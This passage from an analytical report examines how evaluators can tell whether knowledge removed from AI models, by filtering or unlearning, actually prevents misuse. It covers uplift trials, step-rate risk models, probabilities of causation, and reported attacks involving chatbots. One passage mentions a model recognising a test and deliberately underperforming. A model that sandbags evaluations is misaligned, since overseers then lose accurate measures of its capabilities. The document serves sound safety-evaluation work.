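Filtering out one subject usually removes some knowledge of neighbouring subjects too. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which Rathi and Radford had wanted to preserve, and suppression also did some damage to biology knowledge. If a novice then fails with the filtered model, the cause may be the loss of some ordinary fact along with the target knowledge. Evaluators could check this with a third model, trained without an equal amount of harmless text on neighbouring subjects. They could also restore only the target documents. If the capability returns, the collateral losses did not prevent it.

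Multiple-choice tests also distort the results. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from. Three other language models all answered 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, and the researchers excluded those 405 from their main results. On the excluded questions, their unfiltered model scored 73% and the model with the strong filter scored 49%. The difference was 24 points, compared with fewer than 9 on the remaining questions. So the flawed questions raised the scores and exaggerated the effect of the filter, perhaps because spotting the odd option out takes some familiarity with the vocabulary.

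Refusal can also look like ignorance. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) asked several versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model biology questions without answer options, and had language models judge the responses.

| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Contained usable hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
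| Unlearned | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% |

An evaluator who counted only correct answers would conclude that the refusing version knew the least of the three, although nobody had tried to remove its knowledge. The judges found usable detail in more of the unlearned version's responses than were correct, so its wrong answers were not all harmless.

The refusing version scored 1.9% when it was given answer options. A model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25%, so a score far below that is a sign of refusal or avoidance. It could also mean that the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. A model that did this carefully would score close to chance, and its score alone wouldn't distinguish it from a model that knew nothing. Further training on material that can't teach the answers is a better check, because a large improvement means that the model already had the knowledge.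 O'Brien and colleagues' models passed this check, and they had never had the chat training in which developers usually teach models to refuse.

Removing knowledge may also change how well a model refuses. Lee and colleagues trained 24 versions of a model and randomly varied how many of the hazardous answers in its training data were correct. The versions that retained more knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones on neighbouring topics. Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more everyday requests. But the tasks differ, because a model can recognise medicine as a whole as unfamiliar without any medical knowledge, whereas it needs some knowledge of two medical topics to separate them,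 and the filtered models did badly at that. Evaluators who give a filtered and an unfiltered model identical refusal training should therefore record refusals separately, because the two models may refuse different things.

### Randomising people to the two models

All of these experiments tested models without human users. To learn whether a gap in a model's knowledge prevents anyone from succeeding, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a filtered or an unfiltered model and, independently, to work with or without a search engine. As of October 2026, no such trial appears to have been published.

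Suppose someone ran it with our spinach novices and got these results:

| Success rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 4% | 18% |
| Unfiltered model | 12% | 18% |
| Difference made by the missing knowledge | 8 points | 0 points |

Among novices without search, removing the knowledge from the model prevents eight successes per hundred. Among those with search, it prevents none on balance, because they find the solvent elsewhere. If the researchers pooled the two groups, they would get success rates of 11% with the knowledge removed and 15% with it intact, and the four-point difference would be wrong for both groups.

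A developer whose users all have a browser would gain nothing from this filter, and the model would still lose harmless knowledge. The gap would begin to matter if the pages that name the solvent became hard to reach. Similarly, Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers of protein models may need to combine filtering with control over who can get the withheld data.

The trial needs a fifth group, with search and no model, to measure the model's uplift over search. If 11% of that group finished, both models would provide seven points of uplift, and none of it would come from the missing fact.

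In a real trial, the model's knowledge might instead help people more if they have a search engine, because a model that knows the subject can suggest what to search for and spot a bad page. The results could also depend on whether the person or the model does the searching. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that giving a model a search tool adds little, because people can search for themselves. The trial could test this prediction by giving some participants a model that searches and others a separate search engine.

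The trial would need around 1,800 people across its four groups. The two groups without search would need about 180 people each to give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4% to 12%. The two groups with search would need about 730 each to show that the difference between them is below five points.

Another weakness is that each side of the comparison might rest on a single model, which recruiting more people would not fix. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ by chance, and randomly assigning people to the models does not remove that difference. Glarou and Jaggi list their single training run per setting as a limitation, as do Maiwald and colleagues. Researchers could train two or three models of each kind and divide the participants among them, but training is expensive. The contract for O'Brien and colleagues' original training runs came to $476,000, and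 the resulting models were too weak to be of much use to a novice.

Researchers could test this with a harmless subject. They could filter it out of a model's training data, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and give people a practical task in it. They would need a filtered model good enough that people would want its help, and an otherwise identical unfiltered model. So far, only a company that trains large models could readily supply both.

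## Finding which missing step decides the outcome

A trial that assigns people to filtered and unfiltered models would measure what a knowledge gap prevents under present conditions, but not what it would prevent if, for example, novices became better at bench work. To estimate that without running a new trial for every combination of barriers, evaluators can divide the task into steps, estimate how often people complete each one, and multiply the estimates.

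Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the pigment project and 500 find a method that works. Of those, 200 obtain the supplies, 20 of the 200 do the bench work well enough, and 10 of the 20 verify the result. The success rates of the four steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and their product is 0.01, so 1% of the novices finish. Each rate is conditional on having completed every earlier step.

Suppose someone fills the gap in the model's knowledge of solvents, so that every novice has a working method. Alternatively, suppose novices become four times as likely to succeed at the bench.

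| Change | Method | Supplies | Bench work | Verification | Novices who finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Fill the method gap | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Improve bench skill | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8% |

Filling the method gap always doubles the success rate, which adds one success per hundred novices if the starting rate is 1% and four if it is 4%. A developer who measures this gain today, at 1%, would therefore see only a quarter of the gain there will be once novices are better at lab work and start at 4%.

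If nobody can obtain the supplies, the rate for that step is 0, so the product is 0 and every other gap is incidental. The earlier truth table for knowledge, supplies and skill was the special case in which every rate is 0 or 1. Unlike the degree of responsibility, the product doesn't depend on how finely we divide the task. If we split the bench work into applying the pigment (0.25) and timing the run (0.4), 1% of novices would still finish.

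Researchers disagree about whether it matters if a tool makes only some steps easier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), about a protein-generating model, judges that the model could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain for biological misuse. It cites a view that such tools add real risk only if they "unilaterally affect the chain", which seems to mean changing the outcome by themselves. It also cites an opposing mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. Both views have some support if the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Easing any step then raises the overall chance in proportion, but that chance stays very small if one of the remaining steps is nearly impossible.

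Help with early steps can also be obvious at those steps but hard to detect in the final completion rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps but were no more likely to complete all three core tasks. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI helped novices most with the first questions. If help lets 20% more people through one early step and nothing else changes, a completion rate of 6.6% rises to only 7.9%, a difference that a trial with 153 people would be very unlikely to detect.

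### Classifying each gap

An evaluator can turn this arithmetic into a procedure:

1. List the steps without which an attempt can't succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* advises leaving out steps that merely help, and not counting the same cause of failure at two steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, but experts may each picture a different way of doing them, and their estimates then don't fit together.
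2. Estimate each step's success rate with the missing knowledge and without it.
3. Fill each gap alone, and calculate how much the overall success rate rises.
4. Fill each gap after all the others, and calculate the rise again.
5. Compare both rises with a margin set in advance.

If filling a gap alone raises the success rate by at least the margin, the gap is enabling now. If filling it has that effect only after other changes, the gap is enabling only once another barrier is removed. Otherwise, the gap is incidental.

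Suppose the margin is two points and the model lacks four pieces of knowledge, one for each step. Advice about smudged strips would raise the rate for bench work from 0.1 to 0.4. Knowing which shops sell the solvent would make no difference, because the shops are often out of stock. Knowing what the finished bands look like would also make no difference, because novices find pictures online.

| Missing knowledge | Step's rate without it | Step's rate with it | Rise if filled alone | Rise if filled last | Verdict |
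|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which solvent works | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 point | 4 points | Enabling only once another barrier falls |
| Which shops sell it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Incidental |
| Why strips smudge | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 points | 6 points | Enabling now |
| What the bands look like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Incidental |

In a simple chain, two calculations per gap are enough, because every other order gives a rise between those two results. But evaluators should also consider barriers unrelated to the model. If the shops reliably stocked the solvent, knowing its name would add 2.5 points, which is above the margin, even with today's bench skill.

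The verdicts apply only to people with the success rates used to reach them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think tank's guide to testing models, describes every would-be attacker as having a ladder with some rungs already in place, some that AI adds and some still missing. A technician who completes the bench work 80% of the time, but otherwise has a novice's rates, already has a rung that novices lack. For such technicians, knowing the solvent's name raises the chance of success by eight percentage points, so the same gap counts as enabling.

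### Other sources, time and cost

Many people could learn the missing fact from another source, and filling the gap does nothing for them. If q is the share who would find it elsewhere, and they are otherwise like everyone else, then:

gain from filling the gap = (1 − q) × (success rate with the fact − success rate without it)

Suppose that novices who know the solvent finish 2% of the time and those who don't never finish. The method rate of 0.5 means that half of novices find the solvent elsewhere, so filling the gap raises the overall finish rate from 1% to 2%. If a popular new website raises the share who find it elsewhere to 90%, filling the gap adds only 0.2 percentage points, or 0.8 if bench skill also improves. With the website available, the gap is incidental whether or not bench skill improves.

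Another source may be slower or more expensive than the model. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* discusses the sceptics' point that anything a terrorist does with a language model could eventually be done with Google Scholar. It suggests measuring capability by the time and money a task takes, instead of treating it as something people either have or lack. Suppose every novice would eventually find the solvent, but only after 20 hours of searching. If the model named the solvent, the share of novices who find a method wouldn't change. But a novice who spent those 20 hours practising might raise their chance of success at the bench from 0.1 to 0.2, which would double the overall success rate. An evaluator would miss this effect without recording the time and money each step takes.

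Some researchers make cost the main measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who looked for steps that take up at least 10% of a cyberattack's resources and estimated how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. The paper uses probabilities instead, because a cost-based model has to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit.

### Where multiplication goes wrong

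Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give a badly wrong estimate when the same trait affects several steps. Suppose half the novices are careful and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and complete each step 10% of the time. The average rate is 50% at both steps, so multiplying the averages predicts that 25% of novices will complete both. The correct figure is 41%, because most of the people who complete the first step are careful and so are likely to complete the second.

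Multiplying conditional rates gives the right total here. Half of people complete the first step without help, and 82% of those complete the second, so 41% succeed overall. But if a model gets everyone through the first step, the careless novices go on too, and the rate at the second step falls to 50%. Success therefore rises from 41% to 50%, whereas using the original 82% rate would predict a rise to 82%. To avoid this error, evaluators can calculate success separately for each kind of person, or measure the second step among people who had help with the first.

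In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common risk limits for AI companies. Multiplying their rates for the phases of a cyberattack gives 0.084, while evidence from a practice network gives 0.60, about seven times as high. They report this discrepancy and leave it as an open question. Their model leaves out correlation between phases, which would make the product too low if the rates describe average attackers rather than those who reach each phase. The practice network also gives the attacker a fixed way in, so it may omit a difficult step.

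Repeated attempts can change which gap matters most. If novices get ten independent tries at the bench, each with a 10% chance of success, 65% of them succeed at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 6.5% finish the project. Naming the solvent adds 6.5 percentage points, while the advice about smudging, which raises the chance per try to 40%, adds 3.4. With a single try, the advice added three times as much as naming the solvent. Real tries are rarely independent, since a novice with the wrong solvent will fail all ten times. Active Site let participants attempt each task as often as they liked, so multiplying its completion rates by single-try rates from another study would not be valid.

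In a chain of steps, filling a gap matters most after the other gaps are filled, but among alternative routes it matters least then. Suppose two models both lack the solvent's name, and every novice uses both. Filling the gap in either model adds a point, but filling it in the other afterwards adds nothing. An enabling gap can therefore become incidental once another route is open. If a person can pursue only one route, perhaps because they can afford only one bottle, making the worse route easier changes nothing until it overtakes the better one. Evaluators may also overlook a route. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions a standard correction for unlisted routes but leaves it out for simplicity, so its success rates may be too low.

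One piece of knowledge can help at several steps. Suppose some basic chemistry would raise the method rate from 0.5 to 1.0 and the verification rate from 0.5 to 0.75. If overall success starts at 1%, the first improvement alone would raise it to 2% and the second alone to 1.5%, but both together would raise it to 3%. Evaluators should therefore supply the missing knowledge at every step it affects before deciding whether it matters.

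### Through which step an effect runs

A trial of that chemistry advice would show success rising from 1% to 3%, but not which step was responsible. Mediation analysis is the formal way to find out. To measure how much of the rise depends on the method, we imagine novices who have the advice but use only the methods they would have found without it. They would still get help with verification, so 1.5% of them would succeed.

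Let Y(a, M) be the success rate, where a is 1 with the advice and 0 without it, and M₁ and M₀ are the methods that novices would have with and without the advice. Then:

total effect = [Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀)] + [Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)]

2 points = [3 − 1.5] + [1.5 − 1]

The 1.5 points that run through the method are the natural indirect effect, and the remaining 0.5 points are the natural direct effect. This split also depends on the order of the changes. If we change the methods before giving the help with verification, one of the two points runs through the method.

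The analysis needs strong assumptions because researchers can't observe how someone would do if they had the advice but used the method they would have found without it. It assumes that, after adjusting for what was measured, nothing influences both who gets the advice and who finds a method, or both who gets the advice and who finishes. Randomly assigning the advice ensures this. But the analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both finding a method and finishing, and carefulness could easily affect both. Finally, it assumes that the advice itself doesn't change something that affects both, such as a novice's confidence.

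Researchers can avoid much of this by controlling the step directly. They could give every novice a card with a working method, then randomly assign the advice. Success would rise from 2% to 3%, and none of the rise could come from finding a method. Detecting that rise would take about 3,800 people per group. If researchers instead handed novices a finished strip and tested only verification, they would need only about 55 people per group to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But these novices haven't had to complete the earlier steps, so they may be less careful than people who reach verification in a real project.

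### Risk models built from step rates

In 2025, researchers began to use such calculations to estimate the overall risk from AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach of the *Methodology* to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is mostly calculated by multiplying the success rates of the attack's steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

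The study's baseline without AI comes from records of past attacks, mostly from the last two or three years, and an expert reviewed each scenario. The study assumes that any model attackers had in that period was too weak to solve even its easiest test task. The records are incomplete because attackers mainly publicise their successes and victims often publish nothing.

To estimate what AI changes, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine a model that could reliably solve a particular test task but nothing harder. The experts estimated each quantity for attackers who had that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed the results and revised their estimates. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from every expert, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model to simulate five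 different experts.

The team turned these ranges into probability distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer draws a value for each quantity and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the products shows how uncertain the total is. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the rest.

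In the simulations, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

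Murray and colleagues divided the credit among steps in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each step's success rate rose. In the pigment project, the rate doubles for the method and quadruples for bench work, which together multiply overall success by eight. Since log 2 is a third of log 8, the method gets a third of the credit and bench work gets two thirds. These shares don't depend on the order in which the steps are counted. But they are the same whether naming the solvent raises overall success by one percentage point or four, a difference a developer needs to know, and they are undefined if any rate starts at zero.

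*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models a single scenario, an epidemic caused by one person or a very small group. The model uses six quantities to compare present conditions with a hypothetical future in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

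Righetti estimated the rates separately for people with different training, which reduces the shared-cause problem. The number of people able to do the technical work rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

### Checking the estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. The researchers replaced 3 of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. They warned him that it might contain false values, but not which ones.

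| Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| 70% | 90% | A little high |
| 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

In each response, the reviewer favoured a value closer to the original. The researchers concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but one forewarned reviewer and three large changes are weak evidence for that. They published his comments only on the false values, so readers can't tell how often he objected to genuine ones. His agreement with the team also doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

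Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. Moderate errors also compound quickly. Someone who overestimates each of the four rates in the pigment project by half will get 5% instead of 1%. Errors of this size are realistic. When Active Site planned its trial, it assumed completion rates that were more than three times too high for two of the tasks. Righetti notes that two researchers reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism. For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

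Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, unlike a word such as "significant". For now, they recommend using the models for comparisons and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The *Methodology* adds that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and later records show none, the model needs revising. The researchers also hope to register predictions before uplift trials.

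The reply is convincing for comparisons between steps. If the steps don't share a cause, filling the method gap doubles success even if the other three rates are wrong. The reply is less convincing for risk thresholds, which the same researchers want the models to inform, because a threshold is an absolute amount of harm and depends on every number in the chain. The ranges help only partly, because they reflect the experts' uncertainty about each rate but not the chance that the list of steps is wrong or that testers failed to bring out what the AI can do. The *Methodology* acknowledges that failing to bring out the AI's abilities would make all the estimates too low.

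Even a rough calculation can show which step to measure next. An evaluator who doesn't know whether novices succeed at the bench work 10% or 40% of the time can't tell whether knowing the solvent's name raises the overall chance of success by one percentage point or four. Watching 30 novices try the bench work would usually show which rate is closer.

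## Judging a single case after the event

After an attack or a failed attempt, an investigator has to judge one person's case, which step rates and trial results can't settle because they describe groups. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 68.8% of people with language models successfully grew human cells, compared with 55.3% of people with only the internet. A participant who succeeded with a model may have needed it, or may have been one of the many who would have succeeded without it.

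The rates do limit how likely each possibility is. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out those limits for two quantities that Pearl had defined the year before. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a person who had the model and succeeded would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a person who lacked the model and failed would have succeeded with it. In symbols:

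PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

X is 1 if a person had the model, and Y is 1 if the person succeeded. Y₁ and Y₀ are the results the person would have had with and without the model.

Necessity concerns people who succeeded, so it suits an attack that has happened. A claim about a gap in the model's knowledge concerns people who failed, so it needs sufficiency. If X records whether the model supplied a missing fact, the probability of sufficiency is the proportion of people who would have succeeded with the fact, among those who failed without it. Suppose again that 10% of novices finish the pigment project without the solvent's name and 15% with it, and that knowing the name never hurts. Then 5 of every 90 novices who fail without the name, or about 6%, would finish if they knew it. The probability of necessity is higher, because a third of those who finish with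 the name would have failed without it.

### Bounds from the cell culture results

Active Site compared having models with not having them, so its figures are about the models as a whole and not about one gap. Let a be the share of people who would succeed only with a model, b the share who would succeed either way, and c the share who would succeed only without one. Everyone else would fail either way. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix, apart from chance, so:

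a + b = 68.8%

b + c = 55.3%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a − c, which is 13.6% before rounding. Necessity is a divided by the 68.8% who succeed with a model. Sufficiency is a divided by the 44.7% who fail without one.

If a model never makes anyone worse off, c is zero and a is 13.6%. Necessity is then about 20% and sufficiency about 30%. A novice who has failed without a model therefore has about a 30% chance of succeeding with one. This is lower than 69% because the 69% includes people who would have succeeded anyway.

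Without that assumption, a could be larger. It can't exceed either the share who succeed with a model (68.8%) or the share who fail without one (44.7%), so its maximum is 44.7%. The table shows both extremes for 100 people.

| | Models never hurt | Models hurt as many people as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed only with a model | 14 | 45 |
| Succeed either way | 55 | 24 |
| Succeed only without a model | 0 | 31 |
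| Fail either way | 31 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 20% | 65% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 30% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, 45 people would succeed only with a model and 31 would succeed only without one. That is hard to believe, but the two success rates can't rule it out because they are the same in both columns.

Lawyers use the lower limit on necessity, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a ratio above 2, because necessity is then above 50% and the exposure more probably than not made the difference. The ratio for cell culture is 1.25, which puts necessity at 20% or more. Because 20% is a minimum, we can't conclude from it that a model probably made no difference to a particular success.

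Only 5.2% of people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, so a, the share who would succeed only with a model, is between zero and 5.2%. Necessity could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, and an investigator can't tell from these figures whether any of the four people who succeeded with models needed them. But sufficiency is at most 5.2 divided by 93.4, or about 6%, even if models caused some people to fail. Allowing for sampling error in the 5.2% raises that limit to about 14%. If successful misuse is also rare, trials will be much better at putting an upper limit on how many failures a model could have turned into successes than at showing whether the successes depended on a model.

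### Sampling error and bad advice

The cell culture figures so far treat the 153 participants as if they were the whole population. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.62. If models never hurt, necessity could be anywhere from 0% to 38%, and a similar calculation puts sufficiency between 0% and 54%. Without that assumption, necessity could be as high as about 87%, and sufficiency could take any value.

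A larger trial would remove only part of this uncertainty. With about 1,250 people per group, researchers could estimate the 20% to within five points either way, but the range from 20% to 65% would remain, because it exists only because nobody can observe the same person in both conditions. (*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) treats the question of numbers in general.)

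So a lot depends on whether models ever make people worse off. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, so the assumption that models never do is fairly plausible there. For molecular cloning, where the models often gave bad advice, 12 people succeeded with models and 14 without. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it would be surprising if the bad advice had never made someone fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

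Even a little harm from models raises both probabilities. If, out of every 100 people, models misled 5 who would otherwise have grown the cells, the same success rates imply that models helped about 19 who would otherwise have failed. The probability of necessity would then be 27% and the probability of sufficiency 42%. Assuming no harm gives the lowest value of both probabilities, so a developer who reports only those values will tend to understate the model's role.

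Tian and Pearl give a partial test of the assumption that using a model never makes someone fail who would have succeeded without it. If the assumption holds, the overall success rate among people who are free to choose whether to use a model must lie between 55.3% and 68.8%. A rate of 50% would mean either that the assumption is false or that the trial's participants weren't typical.

### Learning more about the person

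Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows that measuring people's characteristics can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the novices are strong and half are weak, with these invented rates:

| | Success with the model | Success without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong novices | 96% | 90% | 6% to 10% |
| Weak novices | 42% | 20% | 52% to 100% |
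| Everyone | 69% | 55% | 20% to 38% |

The overall rates match the trial's, but the upper limit on necessity falls from 65% to 38% because few strong novices fail without the model, so few can need it. The individual verdicts differ even more, since the model was probably irrelevant to a strong novice's success but probably decisive for a weak one's. Active Site has some data of this kind. In its internet-only group, each additional standard deviation on a reasoning test roughly doubled the odds of growing the cells, though participants took the test at the end, after some had left. Knowing part of the causal structure can also tighten the bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

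Attackers also choose to use a model, whereas trial participants are assigned one at random. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit about a drug to show how misleading this difference can be. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug seems to account for only one in eight deaths among people who take it. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug. Of those, 2 per 1,000 die, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who refuse it. Because the refusers are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is the total the trial predicts if nobody took the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 100% instead of 12.5%. The numbers are contrived, but an investigator who applied Active Site's 20% to someone who sought out a model for an attack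 could be just as wrong.

Researchers can get closer to measuring sufficiency by running the trial on people who have so far gone without the treatment, as Tian and Pearl recommend. For the pigment project, they would recruit novices who had failed with search alone and give a random half of them the model for a second try. If 40% succeed with the model and 15% without it, then at least 25 of every 100 such novices would succeed with the model but fail without it.

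### Six questions for an investigator

Accident investigators have a similar problem, since nobody can rerun a particular crash with one part changed. One method they have used in aviation, rail, shipping and computing is why-because analysis. The investigator starts from the accident, lists the factors that directly led to it, then does the same for each factor, and draws the result as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Each factor has to pass a counterfactual test, meaning that its effect would not have happened without it. The factors behind each effect also have to pass a sufficiency test, meaning that together they guarantee the effect. If they don't, the investigator has missed a factor.

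Suppose a novice has separated the pigments, which took steady bench work and the right solvent. The novice had the solvent because they knew its name and a shop sold it to them, and they knew the name because the model supplied it. If a worksheet with the same name lay open on the desk, the link from the model to the knowledge fails the counterfactual test, because the novice would have known the name without the model. If the novice had no money, the list of factors behind the purchase fails the sufficiency test, because knowing the name and finding a shop that sold the solvent were not enough to buy it. The investigator should then find out who paid.

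The counterfactual test applies the but-for test to one link at a time, so it can also miss a cause when another cause was enough to produce the same effect. The investigator should therefore record the model and the worksheet as alternative sources of the same knowledge instead of deleting both. The last step in a chain may not depend on the first, even if each step depends on the one before it, so the investigator should finish by comparing the whole sequence with what would have happened if the model had not answered.

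For a suspected misuse, the graph needs answers to six questions:

| Question | Useful evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person ask? | The complete, dated chat log | What they wanted to know, and when |
| What did the model answer? | Its replies, including refusals and warnings | Whether it offered any help |
| Did the person use the answer? | Notes, purchases, physical remains | Whether the answer contributed |
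| Was the answer correct? | Confidential review by an expert | Whether it helped or misled |
| What other sources did they have? | Search history, books, training, associates | Whether they needed the model |
| Where did the attempt stop? | The last step they completed | Whether a missing answer could have mattered |

Once investigators know who was responsible for the misuse, they have less reason to collect evidence about other sources of information. Without that evidence, they can't show that the person needed the model.

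### What is known about real attacks

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. The driver, a serving soldier, had shot himself moments earlier. The local sheriff said it was the first incident he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that police described several of the man's questions but did not disclose ChatGPT's answers about explosives or firearms. OpenAI responded that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against harmful activities, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT*.

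The public record therefore shows what he asked, but not whether the answers were correct or whether he used them. He may also have drawn on knowledge from nearly two decades in the army, including service in the special forces. According to TRT World's *Highly decorated US soldier 'shot self in head' before Cybertruck blast*, an official from the federal agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that experience. That could mean the man needed little knowledge from anyone, or that he relied on poor information. The sheriff's statement supports the claim that he used ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish that he would have failed without it.

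The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on 17 May 2025 used a chatbot, but an alleged accomplice might have given him the same help. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), records from an AI chat application show that the bomber researched explosives in January. Three days later, the alleged accomplice came to stay for two weeks. He had allegedly shipped the bomber a large quantity of material, and an affidavit describes the two men "running experiments" in a garage. No court had yet tested these allegations, which were made in a criminal complaint.

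The department's statement doesn't give the chatbot's answers. Nearly four months passed between the chat and the attack, so the bomber had time to learn from the experiments or from his visitor. The FBI told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he also had access to many commercially available chemicals. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that analysis of the blast site could not conclusively establish whether the bomb contained the shipped material, which the chat was also about. Investigators would need to settle that before they could say he used the chatbot's answer, let alone that he needed it.

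The records are much better for the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which prosecutors allege that a student killed two people and wounded five. The state attorney's office released more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, going back over a year. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) describes questions about weapons and when the student union was busiest, and many messages about suicide.

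Florida's attorney general said that ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice", and opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and had not encouraged harm, according to CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence* (2026). Both statements could be true, because advice can contribute to an attack even if the attacker could have found it elsewhere. The fact that information is public doesn't by itself show that an attacker would have found it, but a student could learn when a building on his campus is busy by walking past it.

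The outcome also needs a precise description. An answer about timing might have affected how many people the attacker hurt without affecting whether he attacked. The long record of despair raises a separate possibility, that the conversations influenced his decision to attack at all. A test of whether ChatGPT supplied missing knowledge can't detect that kind of influence. (Whether his own choice to kill relieves the developer of responsibility is the question of intervening acts.)

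CBS News also describes a 2026 murder case in Florida in which court documents list a suspect's questions to ChatGPT. In one exchange, the chatbot replied that what he described sounded dangerous. Prosecutors mainly need to prove intent, and a suspect's questions are usually better evidence of it than the chatbot's answers. Court records will therefore often leave out the answers, which a but-for test requires.

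### Lists of incidents

Databases of AI incidents usually set a lower standard than the but-for test. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, calls the AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitates harm. By that standard, a search engine or a library would often be pivotal too. Counting such entries gives the number of reported uses, which can't show how many attacks would have failed without the AI.

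The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, has found at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) analyses twelve plots. Researchers can use such a collection to learn how plotters use chatbots. But every plot in it involved AI, so it can't show whether these plots got further than plots without AI.

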